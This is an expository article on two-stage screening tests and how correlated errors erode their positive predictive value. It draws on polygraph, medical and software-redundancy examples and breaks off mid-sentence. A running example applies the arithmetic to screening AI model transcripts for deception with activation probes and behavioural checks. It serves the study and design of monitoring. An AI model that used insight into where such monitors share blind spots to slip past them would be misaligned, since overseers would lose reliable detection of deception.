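# Two-stage screening for deception and the problem of correlated errors

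## Rare lies, false alarms and the case for a second test

Two-stage screening is a way to find rare cases in a large population with imperfect tests. Every subject takes a cheap first test, the screen. Those it flags take a second, usually more expensive test, the confirmatory test, and count as findings only if they fail that too. Doctors look for tuberculosis and several cancers this way. Security agencies do something similar when they give their staff polygraph tests and investigate those who fail. The procedure can also be used to check AI models for deception. The subjects are then transcripts, the written records of what a model said and did during a task.

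When liars are rare, even a good test will flag far more honest subjects than deceptive ones, because there are so many more honest subjects. In theory, a second test of those flagged clears most of the honest subjects and still catches most of the liars. But the usual calculation assumes that an honest subject who fails the first test is no more likely than any other honest subject to fail the second. If that is wrong, the benefit shrinks, sometimes greatly.

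### What a positive result means

The vocabulary comes from medical diagnosis. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie detectors and their use in security screening, applies it to deception by sorting subjects into four groups. Let *a* be the number of deceptive subjects that the test flags, *b* the number of honest subjects that it flags, *c* the number of deceptive subjects that it passes and *d* the number of honest subjects that it passes. Then:

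- Sensitivity is the share of deceptive cases that the test flags, *a*/(*a* + *c*).
- The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the test flags, *b*/(*b* + *d*). Medical papers more often give the specificity, which is one minus this rate.
- The base rate is the share of deceptive cases among all cases tested, (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are in fact deceptive, *a*/(*a* + *b*).

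Someone who has just failed a lie test, or the official who must decide what to do about it, needs to know the PPV. People are usually told the sensitivity instead, and the two are easy to confuse. Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, work through a well-known example from breast cancer screening. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and mammograms detect 80 of them. Mammograms are also positive for about 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. So 80 of the roughly 1,030 women with positive results have cancer, a PPV of 7.8%. In an earlier study that Binder and colleagues cite, most physicians estimated the PPV at between 70% and 80%, close to the sensitivity and about ten times too high.

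The same count works for any test. Take *N* subjects, a base rate *p*, a sensitivity *s* and a false positive rate *f*. There are *Np* deceptive subjects, of whom the test flags *Nps*. There are *N*(1 − *p*) honest ones, of whom it flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f*. Divide the true alarms by all the alarms, and *N* cancels:

PPV = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Bayes' theorem, the general rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, leads to the same place. It gives the probability of deception after a positive result as

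P(deceptive | positive) = P(positive | deceptive) × P(deceptive) / P(positive)

The first term on the right is the sensitivity and the second is the base rate. The denominator is the total probability of a positive result, which is the sum of *ps*, the probability that a subject is deceptive and flagged, and (1 − *p*)*f*, the probability that a subject is honest and flagged. Substituting these gives the formula above. The version in counts is easier to follow. Binder and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which an average of 24% of participants solved such problems when the numbers came as counts, against 4% when they came as probabilities.

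A third way of writing the result is the handiest once there is more than one test. Expressed as odds, it reads

odds of deception after a positive result = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *s*/*f*

The ratio *s*/*f* is the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how much commoner a positive result is among liars than among the honest. It belongs to the test, and the odds in front of it belong to the population. A manufacturer or a laboratory can therefore publish a sensitivity and a false positive rate, but nobody can publish a PPV without first stating who is taking the test. (The separation is not quite perfect. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* points out, features of a study's design and population can make sensitivity and specificity drift with the base rate too.)

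### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The National Research Council used this arithmetic to show how polygraph screening can be expected to perform when spies are rare. Its example assumes a workforce of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. The accuracy index is the area under the curve that plots a test's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the test will score a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The council chose 0.90 as a generous figure, higher than the research led it to expect from real polygraphs.

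With the threshold set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, the test also flags 1,598 loyal employees, so its PPV is 8 in 1,606, or about 0.5%. Suppose the same test, at the same threshold, were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. It would flag 4,800 suspects, of whom 4,000 would be guilty, a PPV of 83%. In both groups the test catches 80% of the liars and wrongly flags 16% of the honest people. The PPVs differ because half the suspects are guilty, while only one in 1,000 employees is a spy.

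An obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before calling anyone deceptive. The council worked out two stricter thresholds as well.

| Share of liars caught | Suspects flagged: guilty / innocent | PPV | Employees flagged: spies / loyal | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 / 800 | 83% | 8 / 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2,500 / 170 | 94% | 5 / 340 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1,000 / 19 | 98% | 2 / 39 | 4.9% |

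At the strictest threshold, nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do 8 of the 10 spies, and 95% of those who fail are innocent of spying. The overall percentage of correct verdicts is therefore a misleading measure of the test's usefulness. The test correctly classifies 99.5% of the workforce at this threshold, but declaring everybody loyal without testing them would be correct for 99.9%.

For a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half the liars, the National Research Council calculates that a suspect who fails has an 81% chance of being deceptive if half of suspects are lying, while an employee who fails has a 0.4% chance if 1 in 1,000 employees is lying. Across the range that the council examined, the base rate mattered more than either the accuracy of the test or the threshold. For a given test and threshold, there are about 1,000 times as many false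 alarms per liar caught at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2.

Nobody knows the true base rate in a screening programme, and it depends on what the programme is looking for. Minor leaks of classified information are surely much more common than espionage. For the most serious offences, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 may well be too high. The council mentions one major spy caught in the FBI, out of perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history.

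### Combining two tests

If one result is weak evidence, a screener can run a second test, but then needs a rule for when the results disagree. There are two simple options. Under the series rule, the screener judges a subject deceptive only if every test is positive. Under the parallel rule, one positive result is enough. The names vary by field. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call them the AND rule and the OR rule, and note that they are also known as "believe the negative" and "believe the positive", respectively.

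Testing for latent tuberculosis can follow the series rule, with a skin test for everyone and a blood test only for those who react to it. This saves money and means fewer blood draws, but the blood test cannot catch cases the skin test missed. Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate the parallel rule with the stool test for traces of blood, used in patients who might have bowel cancer. A patient can do the test twice, and a positive result on either occasion counts. The parallel rule suits this case because missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary colonoscopy.

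For any two tests, the series rule can only lower the number of subjects flagged, both honest and deceptive, and the parallel rule can only raise it. Where lies are rare, the problem is false alarms, so screeners choose the series rule. The National Research Council likewise saw polygraph screening as closer to the series pattern, though it knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as the second test.

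How far does the series rule lower each number? One fact holds for any two tests:

P(both flag | honest) = P(screen flags | honest) × P(confirmatory test flags | honest and already flagged)

The last factor is hard to estimate. A laboratory that has studied the confirmatory test by itself can report how often it flags honest subjects in general, but not how often it flags honest subjects who have already failed the first test. The usual calculation substitutes the general rate for the missing one. This assumes conditional independence, meaning that among honest subjects, and separately among deceptive ones, one test's result carries no information about the other's.

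Salinas and Stanford (2024) give an everyday example of conditional independence in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*. Carol is more often at home after six in the evening than before. Her dog barks 60% of the time when she is out and 10% of the time when she is in, whatever the hour. Somebody listening from the street will hear the dog bark less in the evening (30% of the time, against 50% earlier in the day), so the barking is related to the hour. But once the listener knows whether Carol is at home, the hour gives no further information about the barking, so the two are independent only conditional on her whereabouts.

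If two lie tests are any good, both flag liars more often than honest subjects, so their results will agree more often than chance across the whole population. That agreement is harmless, since it comes from both tests doing what the screener wants. The independence assumption applies within each group. Among liars alone, or among honest subjects alone, the result of one test should not help predict the result of the other.

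Grant this, and the awkward factor becomes the confirmatory test's ordinary false positive rate. Writing 1 for the screen and 2 for the confirmatory test, the series rule then gives

false positive rate of the pair = *f*₁ × *f*₂

and, by the same argument among the deceptive,

sensitivity of the pair = *s*₁ × *s*₂

Under the parallel rule, a subject escapes only by passing both tests, so the probabilities of passing are multiplied. The sensitivity of the pair is 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂), and its false positive rate is 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂). Ausvet uses these formulas in *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, its online calculator for veterinary epidemiologists, and states the independence assumption alongside them.

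Multiplying the two tests' rates helps the screener because it only slightly lowers a sensitivity near one but greatly reduces a false positive rate near zero. In the breast cancer example, Binder and colleagues add a sonogram with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 7.8%. It confirms 76 of the 80 true positives and only 74 of the 950 false positives, so the PPV rises from 7.8% to 51%, but four cancers are missed.

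### A hundred thousand transcripts

Suppose that a developer has 100,000 transcripts from an AI model and that 100 of them are deceptive, the same base rate of 1 in 1,000 as in the spy example. The screen might be an activation probe, a classifier that scores a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) for deception. The confirmatory test might be a behavioural check, which tests honesty using only what the model says or does, for example by asking it a follow-up question. Suppose also that each has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Each would then be a better lie detector than the council's hypothetical polygraph, which caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 16% of honest people.

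The screen alone flags 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 1.8%. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, derives a formula for the base rate below which PPV falls most sharply. For a test like this one, that threshold is about 19%, where the PPV is still around 81%. Below it, each one-point drop in the base rate lowers the PPV by more than one point. The base rate here is 0.1%, very near the low end of that range.

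The 5,085 flagged transcripts go to the confirmatory test, which flags 81 (90%) of the 90 deceptive ones. If the two tests err independently, it also flags about 250 (5%) of the 4,995 honest ones. The PPV is then 81 in 331, or 24.5%.

| Rule | Deceptive transcripts flagged (of 100) | Honest transcripts flagged (of 99,900) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Both tests, parallel rule | 99 | 9,740 | 1.0% |
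| Both tests, series rule | 81 | 250 | 24.5% |

The series rule removes 95% of the false alarms but loses nine true cases. A human reviewer now reads about four transcripts to find one lie, instead of about 56. Each test has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds of a lie start at 1 to 999, a positive screen multiplies them by 18, and the gain comes from a second positive result, which multiplies them by 18 again.

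Nothing in the formula stops at two. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, gives the PPV after *n* independent positive results as

PPV = *psⁿ* / [*psⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*fⁿ*]

and turns it round to find how many tests a screener needs for any desired PPV. With the numbers above, three tests give 85% and four give 99%. After the fourth, about 66 of the 100 deceptive transcripts remain, in the company of fewer than one honest transcript out of 99,900. If this were how the world worked, anyone with a mediocre lie detector could make a nearly perfect one by running it four times. Balayla does not think that it is. Repeating a test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person reading the result, may not yield a truly independent observation, and Balayla recommends a different test for the second round where one exists.

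The improvement from 1.8% to 24.5% depends on the confirmatory test flagging only 5% of the 4,995 honest transcripts. That 5% is its error rate on honest transcripts in general. But something about each of these transcripts has already set off one detector, so the second test may flag more than 5% of them. The polygraph, for example, responds to bodily arousal, so it can wrongly flag a truthful person who is terrified of a false accusation. A second test that also measures arousal will probably make the same mistake.

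Fanshawe and colleagues call conditional independence a strong assumption, and it fails badly in their own stool-test data. Among 1,299 patients without bowel cancer, 129 had a positive first test and 111 a positive second one. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Nearly half of the patients with a first false alarm therefore had a second. These patients took the same test twice, and the errors of two different tests may overlap less. But the 24.5% figure assumes that errors overlap only by chance.

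## Calculating how much shared errors cost

A shared false positive is an honest case that both lie tests flag, and a shared miss is a deceptive case that both pass. Under the series rule, the only remaining false alarms are shared false positives, so the pair's PPV depends on how many there are. If the tests err independently, the rate of shared false positives is the product of their individual false positive rates. Otherwise, the screener also needs the error correlation φ, which is the correlation between the two tests' yes/no results within the honest cases or within the deceptive ones.

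### The joint false positive rate

This calculation uses only the honest cases. Each test gets a score of 1 for every case it flags and 0 for every case it passes, so the screen's average score is its false positive rate, *f*₁, and the confirmatory test's average score is its false positive rate, *f*₂. For each case, the product of the two scores is 1 if both tests flag it and 0 otherwise. The average product is therefore the joint false positive rate, the share of honest cases that both tests flag.

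Under independence this would equal *f*₁*f*₂. The covariance is the difference between the true joint rate and that figure:

covariance = joint false positive rate − *f*₁*f*₂

Dividing a covariance by the standard deviations of the two scores turns it into a correlation. A score that is 1 with probability *f* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so

φ = (joint false positive rate − *f*₁*f*₂) / √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

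and, rearranged,

joint false positive rate = *f*₁*f*₂ + φ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

The same steps among the deceptive cases give

joint sensitivity = *s*₁*s*₂ + φ√(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)*s*₂(1 − *s*₂))

where φ is now the correlation among deceptive cases, which may be quite different from the one among honest cases. When φ is zero, both formulas reduce to simple multiplication.

The covariance treatment goes back to P. M. Vacek's 1985 paper, *The effect of conditional dependence on the evaluation of diagnostic tests*. Gardner, Stryhn and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, applied covariances to published data on two pig infections and one cattle infection. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, used Vacek's formulas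 to estimate how common a disease is when no available test is perfect.

The correlation term can be large. For the repeated stool test for bowel cancer, Fanshawe and colleagues put φ at 0.479 among patients without cancer, and this term accounts for about 52 of the 63 who had two false positives.

There are limits on φ, because the joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two false positive rates. If the confirmatory test flags only 1% of honest cases, the two tests cannot both flag more than 1%. Suppose that the screen flags 5%. The largest possible φ is then 0.44, and at that point the screen has already flagged every honest case that the confirmatory test flags. In general, if *f*₂ is the smaller rate,

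largest possible φ = √(*f*₂(1 − *f*₁) / (*f*₁(1 − *f*₂)))

which equals 1 only if the two rates are the same. A φ of 0.4 is therefore a moderate overlap for one pair of tests and nearly the worst possible for another.

The joint rate cannot fall below zero either. For two tests that each flag 5% of honest cases, the lowest possible φ is therefore −0.053, at which no honest case fails both. A slightly negative correlation would thus help a screener greatly. Dendukuri and Joseph give the same limits in terms of the covariance, but their model allows only positive values because they consider these the most common in practice.

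### Rarer false alarms, larger losses

How many times more shared false positives are there than the independence calculation predicts? Dividing the joint rate by *f*₁*f*₂ gives the inflation factor:

1 + φ√((1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) / (*f*₁*f*₂))

For two tests with the same false positive rate *f*, this simplifies to 1 + φ(1 − *f*)/*f*. The table shows the result for three values of *f*. The highest, 16%, comes from the hypothetical polygraph in the National Research Council's spy example.

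| False positive rate of each test | Inflation factor | Shared false positives per 100,000 honest cases, φ = 0 | The same, φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1 + 5.25φ | 2,560 | 3,904 |
| 5% | 1 + 19φ | 250 | 725 |
| 1% | 1 + 99φ | 10 | 109 |

A given correlation between two tests' errors increases their shared false positives proportionally more when the tests have lower false positive rates. Compared with independent errors, a φ of 0.1 increases shared false positives by about half when each test has a false positive rate of 16%, and elevenfold when each has a rate of 1%. This happens because the overlap due to chance, *f*², shrinks faster than the overlap due to correlation, φ*f*(1 − *f*). Cutting both rates from 5% to 1% divides the first by 25 but the second by only about five. The cut still reduces the total number of shared false positives, from 725 to 109.

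The second-stage false positive rate makes this easier to see. It is the share of the screen's false positives that the confirmatory test also flags, or the joint rate divided by *f*₁:

second-stage false positive rate = *f*₂ + φ√(*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₁)/*f*₁)

When both tests have the same false-positive rate *f*, this becomes *f* + φ(1 − *f*). The same rate would result if the confirmatory test copied the screen's result in a share φ of honest cases and gave an independent result in the rest. The second-stage rate stays above φ however small *f* becomes. If φ is 0.3, the confirmatory test will wrongly confirm at least 30% of the screen's false alarms, even if it flags only one honest case in a thousand overall.

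Published calculations often leave this out. In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) modelled COVID-19 screening of 100,000 people, such as travellers at a border, of whom 50 were infected. A rapid test with a false positive rate of 3% wrongly flags 2,999 people. If everyone it flags then takes a PCR laboratory test with a false positive rate of 2%, 60 uninfected people and 32 of the 50 infected people test positive on both. About a third of the people who test positive twice are infected. Pokharel and colleagues assumed independence in this analysis because they lacked reliable data, and they list the assumption as a limitation. For these two tests the inflation factor is 1 + 39.8φ, so a φ of 0.1 among uninfected people would raise the 60 false positives to about 300 and cut the PPV to about 10%.

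According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025), the independence assumption is common because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically do not report how the results of one test depend on those of another.

### What happens to the hundred thousand transcripts

In the running example of 100,000 transcripts, each test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. We assume for now that the tests still err independently on the 100 deceptive transcripts, so both tests flag 81 of them. We vary φ only among the honest transcripts.

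| φ among honest cases | Second-stage false positive rate | Honest transcripts that fail both tests | PPV | Transcripts read per lie found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 250 | 24.5% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 724 | 10.1% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 33.5% | 1,673 | 4.6% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 2,622 | 3.0% | 33 |
| 1 | 100% | 4,995 | 1.6% | 63 |

The screen alone has a PPV of 1.8%, and the second test would add almost 23 percentage points if the two tests' errors were uncorrelated. A φ of 0.1 removes nearly two-thirds of that gain, and a φ of 0.3 removes seven-eighths. PPV falls fastest at low values of φ, dropping 14 points between 0 and 0.1 but less than two between 0.5 and 1.

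With a correlation (φ) of 0.1, the confirmatory test flags 14.5% of the honest transcripts that failed the screen and 4.5% of those that passed. A correlation of this size would count as weak in most fields, and here it would be easy to overlook because the test's false positive rate over all honest transcripts is still exactly 5%. A developer who evaluated the confirmatory test by itself, on any number of honest transcripts, would get 5% whether φ was 0 or 1.

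The second test can still be useful when its errors overlap with the screen's. At a φ of 0.5, it clears nearly half of the false alarms, so a reviewer reads 33 transcripts for each lie found instead of 56. It also clears nine deceptive transcripts that the screen had caught. That may be acceptable, but a PPV of 3% is too low to confirm deception.

Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994), in *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, measured a loss of this kind using blood samples from 441 people with healthy thyroids and 112 with underactive ones. One pair of tests measured the total and free amounts of the same thyroid hormone, and each test had a false positive rate of about 5%. For the series rule, they compared the PPV expected if the tests' errors were independent with the PPV calculated from each person's actual pair of results, at several ratios of healthy people to patients.

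| Healthy people per patient | PPV expected under independence | PPV from actual pairs of results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| 9 | 96.1% | 82.1% |
| 27 | 90.3% | 64.9% |
| 81 | 73.5% | 35.1% |

The overlap is the same in every row, but it lowers the PPV only a little where the disease is common and halves it where the disease is rarest. Even the last row is mild compared with the transcripts, which have 999 honest cases for every deceptive one. The 35.1% is a rough figure because it rests on about six healthy people who failed both tests, when one would be expected by chance. Its 95% limits are 22.6% and 62.4%, both below 73.5%.

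The pair had a false positive rate of 1.4%, compared with the roughly 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. Anyone who looked only at specificity could have missed this, because the difference between 98.6% and the expected 99.8% sounds trivial.

Shared errors can matter even when the correlation between two measurements is low. Chiecchio and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between the two hormone levels in healthy people, yet the overlap in this group halved the PPV. As a rule of thumb, they suggest rejecting the independence assumption when the correlation is above 0.3 or when the individual tests have sensitivities or specificities below 95%, and 0.28 falls just under that correlation threshold. The 0.28 is also different from the φ in the formulas above. It describes how the two hormone levels vary together across the whole healthy group, whereas φ describes how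 often the two results fall on the wrong side of their thresholds together. When Chiecchio and colleagues put 0.28 into a standard model with bell-shaped distributions, it predicted a PPV of 51.0%, well above what they observed. They attribute this to the average correlation not properly describing the healthy people with extreme values, who produce the false positives.

### When a second positive lowers the PPV

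Likelihood ratios lead to the same results and show what the second test is worth by itself. After a positive screen, the odds of deception in the running example are 90 to 4,995, or about 1 to 56. A positive confirmatory test then multiplies these odds by

(share of the screen's true positives that the confirmatory test flags) / (second-stage false positive rate)

If the two tests err independently, the confirmatory test's likelihood ratio among screen positives is 0.90/0.05, or 18, the same as in its published figures. If their errors are correlated among honest cases, the ratio drops to 6.2 at a φ of 0.1, 2.7 at 0.3 and 1.7 at 0.5.

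At a ratio of 1, the second result carries no information, and below 1, a second positive is evidence of honesty. In the example, the ratio falls below 1 when φ exceeds 0.89. At a φ of 1, every honest transcript that fails the screen also fails the confirmatory test, but 10% of the deceptive ones pass it. A second positive therefore lowers the PPV from the screen's 1.8% to 1.6%.

A less sensitive confirmatory test becomes misleading at an overlap well below 0.89. Suppose it catches half of the liars and still flags 5% of honest cases. Its likelihood ratio in general use is 10, but among screen positives the ratio falls below 1 once φ passes 0.47, about the level in the stool-test data. At a φ of 0.5, 1.7% of the transcripts that fail both tests are deceptive, compared with 1.9% of those that fail the screen but pass the confirmatory test, so a screener who dropped the second group would discard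 the transcripts slightly more likely to be deceptive.

The series rule usually raises PPV, but Fanshawe and colleagues, citing a 1989 paper by R. J. Marshall, mention that it may fail to when the tests are highly correlated and the correlation differs between honest and deceptive subjects. The difference matters because, if two tests have identical error rates and φ is the same in both groups, the confirmatory result is as likely to repeat the screen's result for a liar as for an honest subject. The likelihood ratio then falls towards 1 as φ rises, but never drops below it.

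Adding more tests does not necessarily help. If errors were independent, four tests like those in the example would bring the PPV to 99%. Suppose instead that 1% of honest transcripts have some feature that sets off every lie test, and that the errors are otherwise independent, with each test still flagging 5% of honest transcripts overall. The φ between any two tests is then about 0.19, and the PPV is 6.5% after two positive results, 6.8% after three and 6.2% after four. Every test flags the 999 honest transcripts with the feature, so more tests cannot rule them out, and each new test misses some of the remaining liars.

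Correlations between pairs do not determine the joint results of three or more tests, either. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, studied two blood tests and a faecal test for a bowel infection in sheep. Their formula for the probability that all three tests are positive includes a covariance for each pair and another term for all three together, with separate terms for infected and healthy sheep.

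### Overlap among the deceptive cases

The tests may also miss the same liars. Under the series rule, a liar escapes by passing either test, so the fewest escape when the same ones pass both. In the running example, each test misses 10 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. The pair misses 10 in all if the two sets of misses are the same, and 19 if they overlap only by chance.

With both sensitivities at 0.90, the joint sensitivity is 0.81 + 0.09φ. A φ of 0.5 among deceptive cases raises it from 81% to 85.5%, and a φ of 1 raises it to 90%. These gains are useful, but they barely raise the PPV. If φ is 0.5 in both groups, the higher sensitivity raises the PPV from 3.0% to 3.2%. If φ is 0.3 among honest cases, even a φ of 1 among deceptive cases raises the PPV only from 4.6% to 5.1%.

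The two effects are so unequal because a high rate has little room to grow. A joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two individual rates, so when two tests have the same rate, overlap can multiply the joint rate by at most one over that rate. This limit is 1.11 for a sensitivity of 0.90 and 20 for a false positive rate of 0.05. The thyroid tests show the same imbalance, even though their lower sensitivity leaves more room for improvement. In patients with underactive thyroids, the two hormone levels had a correlation of 0.81, and the pair's sensitivity was 61.7% instead of the 51.6% expected under independence. But at the lowest base rate, Chiecchio and colleagues found less than half the expected PPV, because the false positive rate was about six times the expected rate.

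### Why the parallel rule reverses the effects

The share of honest cases that the parallel rule flags is

*f*₁ + *f*₂ − joint false positive rate

since adding the two rates counts the shared false positives twice. Whatever increases the joint rate therefore reduces the number of honest cases that the parallel rule flags. If the two tests raise false alarms about the same people, they raise them about fewer people in total. The same subtraction applies to the deceptive cases, where it does harm, because two tests that catch the same liars catch fewer liars between them.

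The table compares the two rules in the running example when errors are independent and when φ is 0.5 in both groups.

| Rule and error | Independent errors | φ = 0.5 in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Series: honest transcripts flagged | 250 | 2,622 |
| Series: deceptive transcripts missed | 19 | 14.5 |
| Parallel: honest transcripts flagged | 9,740 | 7,368 |
| Parallel: deceptive transcripts missed | 1 | 5.5 |

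Correlation inflates the one error rate under each rule that comes from multiplying two small numbers. This is the false positive rate for the series rule and the miss rate for the parallel rule. If two tests each miss 10% of liars, correlation multiplies the proportion of liars missed by both tests by 1 + 9φ. The PPV of the parallel rule changes little, from 1.0% to 1.3%. The difference was also small in the thyroid data, where Chiecchio and colleagues expected a PPV of 11.6% under the parallel rule and observed 10.0%, with 81 healthy people per patient.

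These reversals do not depend on where a screener sets the thresholds. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, studied breast cancer screening by an AI system and a radiologist. In the series arrangement, the AI dismisses mammograms that score below a fixed threshold and the radiologist reads the rest. They measured performance by the area under the curve of sensitivity against false positive rate, over all the thresholds the radiologist might use. They proved that this area grows as the correlation between the AI's and the radiologist's scores rises among women with cancer, and shrinks as it rises among women without cancer. Both effects reverse if the AI instead recalls high-scoring women without waiting for the radiologist, which is a form of the parallel rule. The proof covers several standard models of how two sets of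 scores can be related, and results from three sets of real mammograms were consistent with it.

For a programme that uses the parallel rule, the correlation that matters is therefore the one among the deceptive or diseased cases. The first stool test in Fanshawe and colleagues' study had a sensitivity of 90%. They calculated that adding a repeat test under the parallel rule would detect 99% of bowel cancers if the two tests were independent, 94.5% if φ were 0.5, and 92.2% if φ were 0.75. In their data, which included only ten patients with cancer, the repeat test detected no additional cancers because it also missed the one that the first test missed.

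## Choosing a second test that makes different mistakes

Under the series rule, a confirmatory test is useful if it clears the honest subjects whom the screen wrongly flagged. A test built by a different team may not do this, because some honest subjects look more deceptive than others, and two teams working independently can build tests that misjudge the same people.

### Hidden differences between honest subjects

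Suppose that a share *h* of honest subjects has some feature that makes false alarms more likely, such as an unusual fear of being accused, and that nobody records it. Among subjects with the feature, the screen has a false positive rate of *u*₁ and the confirmatory test a rate of *u*₂. Among the rest, the rates are *v*₁ and *v*₂. Suppose also that the two tests err independently within each group. Then

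joint false positive rate = *hu*₁*u*₂ + (1 − *h*)*v*₁*v*₂

The screen's overall rate is *hu*₁ + (1 − *h*)*v*₁, and the confirmatory test's is *hu*₂ + (1 − *h*)*v*₂. Subtracting the product of these two from the joint rate gives the covariance, which simplifies to

covariance = *h*(1 − *h*)(*u*₁ − *v*₁)(*u*₂ − *v*₂)

So two tests that are independent within each group become correlated overall if the feature raises both error rates. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) derives a relationship like this for a hidden yes/no feature. It also compares several other kinds of hidden feature and finds that the covariance is largest for a yes/no feature that very strongly affects both tests.

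In the running example of 100,000 transcripts, suppose that 10% of the honest ones have such a feature, and that each test wrongly flags 32% of these and 2% of the rest. Each test's overall false positive rate is still 5%. The covariance of their errors is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.0081, which raises the joint false positive rate from 0.25% to 1.06%. The error correlation φ is 0.17.

The screen flags 4,995 honest transcripts. Nearly two-thirds of them (3,197) have the feature, though only a tenth of all honest transcripts do. The confirmatory test does worst on transcripts with the feature, flagging 1,023 of these 3,197 but only 36 of the other 1,798. Both tests also flag 81 deceptive transcripts, so the PPV is 7.1%, instead of the 24.5% expected if errors were independent.

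A covariance of 0.0081 raises the joint false positive rate from 0.0025, the rate if the two tests' errors were independent, to 0.0106. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence* reports that ignoring a hidden feature of moderate strength usually causes little bias, but that result concerns statistical models that estimate the accuracy of tests when nobody knows the subjects' true state. In that setting, an error of 0.0081 hardly matters to an estimated sensitivity of 0.90.

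The covariance is zero if the feature affects only one of the tests, because the formula multiplies the two differences. The next table keeps the same screen and varies the confirmatory test, which always catches 90% of the deceptive transcripts that reach it.

| Confirmatory test's false positive rate: with the feature / without it | Overall rate | Honest transcripts that fail both tests | PPV |
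|---|---|---|---|
| 32% / 2% | 5% | 1,059 | 7.1% |
| 10% / 10% | 10% | 500 | 14.0% |
| 5% / 5% | 5% | 250 | 24.5% |
| 1% / 5.4% | 5% | 130 | 38.4% |

The test in the second row produces twice as many false alarms overall as the one in the first row, yet it doubles the PPV because the feature that causes the screen's errors doesn't affect it. The test in the last row is unusually accurate on the transcripts the screen gets wrong, so its errors are negatively correlated with the screen's, and the PPV is higher than it would be if the errors were independent.

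### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few fairly reliable programs make one extremely reliable system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why using separate teams is not enough to make programs fail independently. For each input, some share of all programmers would write a program that gets it wrong. The average of this share over the inputs is the failure rate of a program picked at random. Two programs picked at random both fail on a given input with probability equal to the square of its share, so their joint failure rate is the average of the squares. If failures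 were independent, the joint rate would be the square of the average, which is lower by the variance of the share. Failures are therefore independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that programmers are equally likely to get every input wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Each coin independently lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The hidden-feature formula is the same result for a false positive rate that takes only two values. A rate of 32% for a tenth of subjects and 2% for the rest has a variance of 0.0081, which is the covariance in the transcript example.

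Correlated failures matter even when programs rarely fail. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical but plausible case in which no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and at most 10% of programs fail on any other input. An engineer would need 17 programs to bring the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. If there are inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding programs can eventually make the vote worse.

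Their theorem describes the average over programs drawn at random from one population of programmers. A particular pair may share far fewer mistakes than the average pair, so choosing a pair carefully can still help.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those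 of a heavily tested reference program.

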